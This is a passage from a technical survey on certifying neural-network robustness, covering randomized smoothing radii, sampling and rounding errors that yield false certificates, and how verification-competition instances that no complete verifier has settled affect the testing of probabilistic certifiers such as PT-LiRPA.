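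Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Certifiers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest value it can have, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes, the proof is short. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ, so that the cloud of noisy copies shifts too. We know only that the network answers A on a share p_A of the original cloud, so we look for the network that would lose the most votes. It answers B where the shift adds the most weight, which is the far side of the cloud in the direction of δ. This makes it a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. After the shift, its vote for A is

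Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

When the input shifts by δ, the worst-case network with a given p_A still gives the original class more than half of the noisy votes as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and any other network with the same p_A gives that class at least as many.

Since this worst network exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The true radius for a particular network may still be much larger. For example, a network might err only on stripes that are much narrower than σ and cover 10% of the space. It then classifies about 90% of the noisy copies of any input correctly, so the smoothed classifier never changes its answer and its exact radius is unlimited. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.64. The original network still has a counterexample close to every input.

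### Sampling and the ceiling

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the computation needed to estimate p_A from noisy copies among the method's main limitations. The certifier replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound, which exceeds p_A with probability at most α. The guarantee has no other source of randomness.

For example, if a linear classifier's boundary is at distance 1 from the input and σ = 0.5, the exact vote is Φ(2), or 97.7%. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the lower bound is typically about 97.6%, so the certified radius is about 0.99.

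If all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound is the α^(1/n) from the earlier section, so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius the certifier can return |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Even if the linear classifier's boundary were at distance 10, the certifier would return a radius of at most 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A certified radius far below the exact one may therefore reflect only the number of noisy copies. The certifier has failed to certify the larger radius, but the one it returned is still valid.

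### Exact answers for linear and very small networks

Smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier with weights w and offset b unchanged. Its exact Euclidean radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so any larger certified radius is false. The formula gives this same distance when it uses the exact vote.

This makes linear classifiers a sensitive test of the certifier's code. In the example above, the certified radius exceeds 1 whenever the confidence bound on the vote fails, and with 100,000 copies the standard Clopper–Pearson bound fails at a rate just under α. In 10,000 runs, a correct program should return about nine or ten false certificates. More than 20 would be strong evidence of a fault. Zero would be too, since a correct program has less than a one in 10,000 chance of returning none.

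A two-class test can't reveal mistakes in how the certifier handles many classes. If the certifier estimates p_B separately instead of using 1 − p_A, its bounds for all the classes must hold at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier papers divided α incorrectly between these bounds, and gives a counterexample to dividing α by two. Dividing α by the number of classes is safe but conservative, so the paper groups unlikely classes together, which leaves three to five groups on ImageNet instead of 1,000 classes. To check this step, a tester can replace the network with a random number generator that returns each class with a known probability, then count how often the certifier's bounds miss the known values.

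Because the toy network has only two inputs, we can compute the vote directly. The network classifies inputs correctly inside a 154.3-degree wedge with its tip at the origin, and is wrong or tied everywhere else. The vote at (0, 1) is therefore the probability that (0, 1) plus Gaussian noise lands in the wedge. The original network's exact radius in Euclidean distance is 14/√925, or about 0.460.

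| σ | Exact vote for the right answer | Exact radius of the smoothed network | Formula with the exact vote | Typical certified radius, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 0.457 | 0.456 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.411 | 0.408 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 55.1% | 0.256 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 5 | 47.9% | None, wrong at (0, 1) | None | None |

The formula loses about 1% or less here because a 154-degree wedge is almost a half-plane. Sampling loses more, especially when the vote is close.

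At σ = 2, the smoothed network fails at a distance of 0.256 from the input, although a verifier could correctly prove that the original network is right everywhere within 0.4.

For networks with a handful of inputs, the branch-and-bound program PV can bound the vote under Gaussian noise. This gives p_A at one point, but the exact radius depends on the vote at every point nearby. The radius formula applies wherever we know the vote, so if the vote at some point x′ is 60%, the smoothed answer can't change within 0.253σ of x′. A tester can prove that a larger ball is safe by covering it with smaller balls certified this way. The number of smaller balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for very small networks.

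### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

For an image classifier, the tester can only look for counterexamples. An attack that succeeds inside the certified radius would refute the certificate. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond its certified radii, where a success doesn't refute the certificate but limits how much larger the exact radius can be.

Confirming such a counterexample takes more than one majority vote. Suppose the certified radius in the linear example is 0.987. At a point that far toward the boundary, the base classifier still labels about 51% of noisy copies correctly, so the certificate is true. But in a vote of 100 copies, the wrong class wins about 38% of the time. An attack that tries 1,000 nearby points will almost certainly find one that seems to refute the certificate.

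*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) raises this objection to the attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022). Jin and colleagues smoothed a small network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart and certified about 2,000 images with α = 0.001. They searched for a perturbation that fooled the original network, then tried 1,000 points that differed from it only by rounding. They counted the attack as a success if the majority answer changed at any of these points inside the certified radius.

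| σ | Success rate, 100 copies | Success rate, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Most of these rates are far above 0.1%, but they fall steeply as the number of copies increases, as we would expect if many of the successes came from chance errors in the vote. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certifier's own error probability.

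A better check is to run the certifier at the suspected counterexample. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius the certifier returns around the attacked point for the wrong class. If the certifier returns any radius for the wrong class, the point is a counterexample with confidence 1 − α. The tester needs to use fresh noise for this check and divide α by the number of points checked.

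An abstention isn't a counterexample either. The program that users run takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies, and Cohen and colleagues' version abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions inside a correctly certified radius by moving the input to a point where the vote is nearly tied. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked smoothing as a working defense and found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that stop attacks while preserving accuracy.

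### False certificates from rounding

Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein show that rounding can produce false certificates at any sample size. Their simplest example is a function of one input that subtracts a fixed pixel value, 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether rounding changed the result. For noisy copies of 210/255, the result is almost always unchanged, because the computer produced each copy by adding noise to that value. The vote is therefore unanimous, and the certifier returns a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with a tighter confidence bound. An input of 0 is inside that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but there the vote for "unchanged" falls to 46% and the smoothed answer is different.

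The proof depends on the overlap between the noise clouds around nearby inputs. After rounding, two clouds in thousands of dimensions can have almost no overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, Voráček and Hein find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in any pixel value, yet a noisy copy of the first has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. A network that detects this difference can behave in unrelated ways on the two images.

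They use this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, although every image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. Using more noisy copies would only increase the certifier's confidence.

Their repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values before passing it to the network, making the rounding part of the classifier. The program then draws the grid values directly from random integers, using probabilities calculated in exact arithmetic. With this change, the certified radius in the one-input example falls to 0.6, which is correct.

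The repair makes almost no difference on ordinary networks. For one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it, on 500 images. This suggests that rounding rarely matters for networks not designed to exploit it, but Voráček and Hein point out that failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

The repair is fast only if the program reuses noise across images. It then takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method and 31.70 for the repair with fresh noise. Reuse keeps the guarantee for each image but makes errors on different images dependent. A test that counts false certificates should use fresh noise, because the trial counts from the earlier sections assume independent runs.

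Rounding can also affect the ground truth. Jin and colleagues computed the exact radius of random linear classifiers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For about half of the classifiers, they found points inside the computed radius that changed the answer, because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. When they calculated the size of the perturbation with guaranteed bounds, their attack's success rate fell to about 5%. They propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic, rounding outward at every step, and reporting the lower end of the resulting interval. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

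The excess is usually tiny, often around the 13th decimal place, but Jin and colleagues constructed a case where it reached the thousands. In the linear test above, sampling typically shortens the radius by about 0.01, so ordinary rounding of the exact distance won't change the number of false certificates.

### How large is the gap in practice?

Recent work compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. These bound the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy from below and above only if the attack targets that classifier. Delattre and colleagues find a clear gap between the two on CIFAR-10 and attribute part of it to the smoothness of real networks. The worst-case network in the certificate's proof switches abruptly from one class to the other. A network whose class probabilities can change by at most L per unit of distance needs a distance of at least 1/L to switch, so its provable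 radius is larger. This matters most when σ is small compared with 1/L.

Delattre and colleagues' adjusted radii come closer to the accuracy under attack, but they are not certificates, because they depend on an estimate of L found by gradient ascent, which may be too low. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a safe upper bound on L, but it can be too large to be useful. For a 110-layer network trained without noise, this bound was 23 billion, while the local estimate was 235. Delattre and colleagues also did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, so they expect their accuracy under attack to be slightly too high. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weak attack.

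*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and attributes them to using only 200 noisy copies per input. But the attack could change every coordinate by up to ε, while the certificate covered only a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The accuracy under attack also counted only inputs that the model had originally classified correctly, while the certified accuracy counted all inputs. The paper calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof.

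Neither study computed the exact radius of a smoothed classifier, so neither shows how much of its gap comes from the formula, the sampling or the attack.

### Smoothing and deterministic verifiers in one table

Li and colleagues benchmark deterministic and probabilistic certificates separately, because the two have "different semantics" and apply to different kinds of model. For deterministic methods, they run several verifiers on the same networks. For smoothing, they compare the best result that training and certification achieve together.

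Running randomized smoothing and a verifier on the same network would also favor whichever method the network was trained for. A network trained to classify noisy images well may have many ReLUs that can change state, which makes it hard to verify. A network trained for a verifier tends to do poorly on noisy images.

The choice of region to certify also matters, because with d inputs a Euclidean ball of radius r contains only a box of half-width r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, certifying a box of half-width 2/255 takes a radius of 0.43, and 8/255 takes 1.74. In Li and colleagues' leaderboard of August 2022, smoothing led at 2/255 with 68.2% certified accuracy, but the top five entries at 8/255 were all deterministic, the best with 40.06%. Comparisons in Euclidean distance would favor smoothing, so a fair table needs results for both regions.

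Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, put the two kinds of method in one table, with columns for the guarantee and the cost. Their ImageNet results at a Euclidean radius of 0.14 look like this with a column added for the classifier:

| Method | Certified classifier | Guarantee for each image | Certified and correct | Network runs per image |
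|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Smoothed version of a ResNet | May be wrong with small probability | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| Deterministic verifier | A network of a different design | Certain, apart from bugs and rounding | 35.0% | 1 |

Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the deterministic result, which they took from another paper, is not directly comparable with their own method, ProxC. ProxC replaces most of the sampling with a test that takes little compute. It guarantees only that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs receive a false certificate, meaning one issued although an attack has changed the answer. In their experiment α was 5% and ProxC certified 56% of images, so the guarantee would allow about 9% of its certificates to be false. A single false certificate therefore doesn't refute the guarantee, and testing it requires a random sample of inputs.

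A table that includes smoothing should follow a few more rules:

- Treat each row as a complete system of training, classifier and certifier. The results don't show which certifier is better.
- Use one value of σ per row. Cohen and colleagues report the best σ for each radius, 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and 1.0 for a radius of 3. These are different classifiers, so no single one achieves all the results.
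- Report accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In the same results it was 67% for σ = 0.25 and 44% for σ = 1.0.
- Count false certificates against the ground truth for that row's classifier. If the only evidence is an attack, label the count as a lower limit.

Two-class linear classifiers allow a more direct comparison. Smoothing doesn't change them, so a tester can run a smoothing certifier and a deterministic verifier on the same instances and Euclidean region, and score both against the exact distance to the decision boundary.

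## Instances that no complete verifier has settled

Linear classifiers and very small networks are simple enough to have exact answers. But people mostly want probabilistic certificates for larger networks, where complete verifiers often run out of time, leaving no exact answer to check the certificate against.

### Why hard instances lack an answer

Exact verification is NP-complete, and the number of cases can double with every ReLU that can change state inside the region. A verifier skips most of these cases if its lower bound on the margin is well above zero, so its running time also depends on how close the region comes to a counterexample.

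In the toy network, the straight-line bound with limits from interval arithmetic proves robustness without splitting up to ε = 0.26. Between 0.26 and the exact radius of 0.341, the verifier has to split, although all of these boxes are robust. Just above the radius, counterexamples fill only a tiny corner of the box. In a network with thousands of undecided ReLUs, proving robustness below the radius may take years, and every attack may miss the small failing corner above it.

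Unsettled instances tend to lie near the exact radius, where a small error in a probabilistic certifier is most likely to change the verdict.

### How many instances stay open

The table uses Ladner and colleagues' totals for the regular track of the 2026 competition. For each benchmark, it shows the most instances that any one tool proved robust and the most that any one tool refuted. Subtracting both from the size of the benchmark gives an upper limit on the number of open instances, since other tools may have settled some of the rest. The counts exclude SobolBox's "robust" answers, which come from sampling, and ACT's disputed answers on the vision transformers.

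| Benchmark | Instances | Proved robust | Refuted | Open, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 (39%) |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 (37%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |
| CORA, image classifiers | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 (16%) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 (11%) |
| YOLO, object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 (8%) |
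| Four others | 250 | 177 | 69 | 4 (2%) |
| Thirteen others | 2,166 | 1,298 | 868 | 0 |
| All | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,183 | 208 (6.2%) |

If ACT's answers on the vision transformers are right, at most 131 instances (3.9%) are open. The overall share is low partly because all 1,080 instances from one benchmark, a sentence classifier with 30 inputs, are settled. The six benchmarks at the top of the table contain 198 of the 208 open instances, and 22% of their instances are open.

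A verifier can earn points on every instance of a benchmark without settling them all. One extended-track benchmark, on adaptive cruise control, has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, and none of the three was penalized. At least one instance therefore earned points both as robust and as not robust, probably because the rules tolerate near-miss counterexamples.

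An instance is open only relative to a time limit, and the limits in the 2024 verification competition are short, averaging about 100 seconds on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and 360 seconds on the certified-training benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) puts a question mark next to instances that no entrant solved within these limits, including four of the first twelve CIFAR-100 instances.

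### What the settled instances leave out

A test that scores only settled instances favors easy ones. Robust instances that a verifier proves quickly usually have bounds that clear the threshold with room to spare. That slack hides errors in a method like PT-LiRPA, which computes its bounds from limits estimated by sampling.

The non-robust instances are also easy. The baseline tool SuperSimple searches for counterexamples using only a standard gradient attack. It found 205 on the certified-training, CIFAR-100, CORA and TinyImageNet benchmarks, where the best results by any tool on each benchmark add up to 210. If a certifier runs an equally strong attack first, only about five of these 210 instances reach its statistical step. Five trials without an error rule out only error rates above 45%.

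A tester can avoid selecting only settled instances by scoring the open ones twice, once as if the certifier were right on all of them and once as if it were wrong on all of them. The gap between the two scores shows how much the open instances could affect the result.

The same method applies to networks. Ladner and colleagues report two networks trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, for which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image:

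| Network | Proved correct and robust | Time-outs | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

Either network could be the more robust one because their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, although counting time-outs as failures puts the narrower network almost six points ahead. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which introduced GCP-CROWN, reports both ends of such a range, with the share of images proved robust as the lower end and the share that survive an attack as the upper end.

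### Running longer and trying other tools

Running the verifier for longer is the simplest response to a time-out, but the benefit is limited. If each additional ReLU to split doubles the work, a run ten times as long can handle only about three more ReLUs.

A different tool may help more, because verifiers bound and split differently. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports an ACAS Xu instance that nnenum proved in 4.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 59 seconds, while Marabou, PyRAT and NeuralSAT gave no answer. Testers should try tools that work differently, since two that share a bounding library will often fail to settle the same instances.

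### Bracketing the exact radius

If the instance remains unsettled, the tester can vary ε, as in the binary search described earlier, to bracket the exact radius between the largest ε proved robust and the smallest ε refuted.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) call the exact radius the critical ε. They look for it with a k-binary search, which runs k verification queries at once, each at a different radius. When one query finishes, the program stops any others that its result makes unnecessary.

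With k = 3 and steps of 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.63, the search on the toy network takes three rounds:

1. It tests 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48. The network is robust at 0.32 and not at 0.48. If the proof at 0.32 finishes first, the query at 0.16 can stop.
2. It tests 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44. A counterexample at 0.36 makes the other two queries unnecessary.
3. It tests 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. The network is robust at 0.34 and not at 0.35, so the radius lies between them.

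Time-outs and memory errors widen the bracket. If the queries from 0.33 to 0.36 had all timed out, we would know only that the radius lies between 0.32 and 0.37.

Testers can use the bracket to score certifiers that report a radius. A certified radius is correct if it is at most the largest proved size, false if it is at or above the smallest refuted size, and unresolved if it is in between. If a certifier only answers yes or no, testers can run it at several sizes and look for "robust" answers at or above the smallest refuted size.

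Bosman and colleagues also suggest that the distribution of critical values across images can support assumptions about images whose value is missing. For 11 of 12 digit classifiers, they found that the data fit a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. A tester could use such a curve to estimate how likely an open instance is to be robust, but the instance would still have no label, and the estimate would assume that images with time-outs follow the same curve as the others. The approach is also least reliable for the networks on which testers need it most. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit the log-normal curve, and complete verification of the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs took too long to give dependable distributions.

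### Searching harder for a counterexample

One valid counterexample settles an instance, so a stronger attack is worth trying even after several have failed. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, one random start in seven is on the counterexample's side of the ridge, so the chance that every start misses it is about 5% with twenty starts and 1% with thirty.

An unfinished verifier run can also guide the search for counterexamples. Any counterexamples must lie in the cases the verifier has not ruled out, and the point where its lower bound is lowest is a good place to start an attack. At ε = 0.4 in the toy network, that point is the corner (0.4, 0.6), which is a counterexample.

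The traffic-sign benchmark shows how much the number of counterexamples found can depend on the search method. Its networks use the sign function, which is flat except for one jump, so a plain gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. Among the 45 instances, PyRAT found one counterexample, Vibecheck found 22 and α,β-CROWN found 36. No tool proved any instance robust. Without α,β-CROWN, at least 13 non-robust instances would have stayed open, and treating open instances as robust would have mislabelled them.

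### Shrinking the problem

If no tool can settle an instance, the tester can study smaller versions of it by reducing ε, letting only some of the inputs change, or training a smaller network of the same design. A counterexample in a smaller region also refutes the original instance, but a proof covers only the smaller region. Results on a smaller network do not settle the original instance.

Smaller versions are mainly useful for testing whether a certifier errs more often as the problem gets harder. The certified-training benchmark suggests one way to grade difficulty. It groups 60,000 verification tasks by how long α,β-CROWN took: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and time-outs. A tester could run a certifier on non-robust instances from each of the three settled groups.

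With 60 instances per group, finding no false certificates in a group rules out only error rates above 4.9%. If the certifier issued 0, 2 and 7 false certificates in the three groups, the tester should expect a false certificate rate above 10% among non-robust instances that time out. Few non-robust instances take a verifier minutes, because a gradient attack solves most of them in seconds. The tester may have to create slow ones by setting ε slightly above the exact radius in smaller networks.

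Time is only one measure of difficulty, and for a certifier based on sampling, the number of inputs probably matters more. In the earlier calculation for PT-LiRPA, the share of sampled limits that were too narrow rose steeply with the number of inputs. A certifier can agree with the ground truth on every instance with five inputs and still be unreliable on images, so the scale should include several input sizes.

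### Returning when verifiers improve

Better verifiers keep settling instances that earlier ones could not. On oval21, a set of image classifiers from the 2021 competition, the best three earlier tools each proved 11 of 27 instances robust. GCP-CROWN proved 22, so each of those three had left at least 11 robust instances unproved.

To benefit from this, testers have to keep the network file, exact region, certifier's answer and random seed for each open instance so that others can rerun it. A benchmark's name is not enough to identify the instances, because the competition can draw new ones under an old name. For example, the 2022 competition used a different sample of oval21. Marzari and colleagues ran the 2023 version of TllVerifyBench, which had 15 robust and 17 non-robust instances, but the 2026 version had 20 and 12.

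### The eight open verdicts from PT-LiRPA

In the competition test described earlier, PT-LiRPA certified 92 instances as robust on the two image benchmarks, CIFAR biasfield and TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN proved 84 of them robust and timed out on the other eight, two on biasfield and six on TinyImageNet. If the 84 proofs are correct, between 0 and 8.7% of PT-LiRPA's certificates on these benchmarks are false.

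The 99% confidence level applies only to non-robust instances. The two benchmarks have four known non-robust instances, and PT-LiRPA certified none of them. If all eight open instances are also non-robust, PT-LiRPA wrongly certified eight of twelve non-robust instances, or 67%.

The eight instances are open only in the sense that α,β-CROWN timed out on them, with a limit of 300 seconds for each biasfield instance and 200 seconds for each TinyImageNet one. If every time-out used its full limit, the settled instances took about 13 seconds each on average, so the eight are clearly harder. But Marzari and colleagues do not report running α,β-CROWN for longer or trying a second complete verifier.

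Later competition results do not settle the question. The 2023 organizers reran the 2022 benchmarks. On biasfield, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 72 instances and refuted one, leaving three open, one more than in the test by Marzari and colleagues. NeuralSAT proved 67 and refuted one.

The 2023 report gives only a combined total for TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, with 69 instances proved and 3 refuted by α,β-CROWN. Marzari and colleagues also found three non-robust instances, all on TinyImageNet. If the instances were the same, the rerun found no new counterexample, but that is little evidence about whether the six are robust. The later TinyImageNet benchmark has 200 instances instead of 24, and the 2026 competition did not include biasfield.

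*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists results for individual instances, but Marzari and colleagues do not identify their eight. The instances that no tool solved in 2022 are the obvious candidates.

Settling the eight instances would not take much computing. In the original test, α,β-CROWN ran through all 96 instances in the two benchmarks in about 50 minutes. Repeating that run with the same limits should identify most or all of the eight. Running a 2026 verifier for 24 hours on each would then take at most eight days on one machine, and a strong attack could run at the same time. One valid counterexample would show that PT-LiRPA can issue a false certificate on a trained image classifier.

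### Is a 99% answer worth having?

Marzari and colleagues argue that a probabilistic answer is valuable where formal methods give none. For these eight instances the alternative is "unknown", which doesn't help someone deciding whether to use the network. Ladner and colleagues note that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees within a reasonable budget.

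The opposing view is that a confidence level tested only on easy instances can only be assumed to hold on hard ones. Troxell and colleagues make a related point about the competition, warning that the assumption that unrefuted instances are robust may be more fragile than people expect.

On ordinary image classifiers, most instances that survive a plain attack seem at first to be robust. On the four benchmarks where SuperSimple found 205 counterexamples, other tools have since proved 318 of the remaining instances robust and refuted about five. So about 98.5% of the surviving instances that were later settled are robust.

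This also means that a program with no statistical method could do as well by labeling as robust every instance that survives a plain attack. It would be right on 318 of 323, which is hard to distinguish from PT-LiRPA's agreement with α,β-CROWN on settled instances.

How much a certificate adds depends on the share of open instances that are non-robust and the certifier's error rate on those instances, both of which are unknown. The table shows how many of the eight verdicts we would expect to be false, assuming PT-LiRPA certifies every robust instance.

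| Share of open instances that are not robust | Error rate 1% | Error rate 50% | Error rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, as among the settled survivors | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 2.7 | 4 |

In the upper row, nearly all eight verdicts would be right even if PT-LiRPA certified everything, so the certificate adds almost no evidence beyond the attack's failure. In the lower row, the certificate is valuable if the error rate is really 1% and misleading if it is 50%.

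The evidence does not show which row applies. The oval21 results suggest the upper one, since many open instances turned out to be robust. The traffic-sign results point the other way, but those networks are unusual. The error rate is also uncertain because the PT-LiRPA test had only 24 non-robust instances and the published experiments do not appear to meet the theorem's conditions for 99%.

A probabilistic "robust" verdict on an open instance still helps testers decide which instances to examine first. If a certifier does not certify an instance of a kind it usually handles, that instance deserves a longer verifier run and a stronger attack. But testers should record the "robust" verdict as unconfirmed and not use it as ground truth for another certifier.
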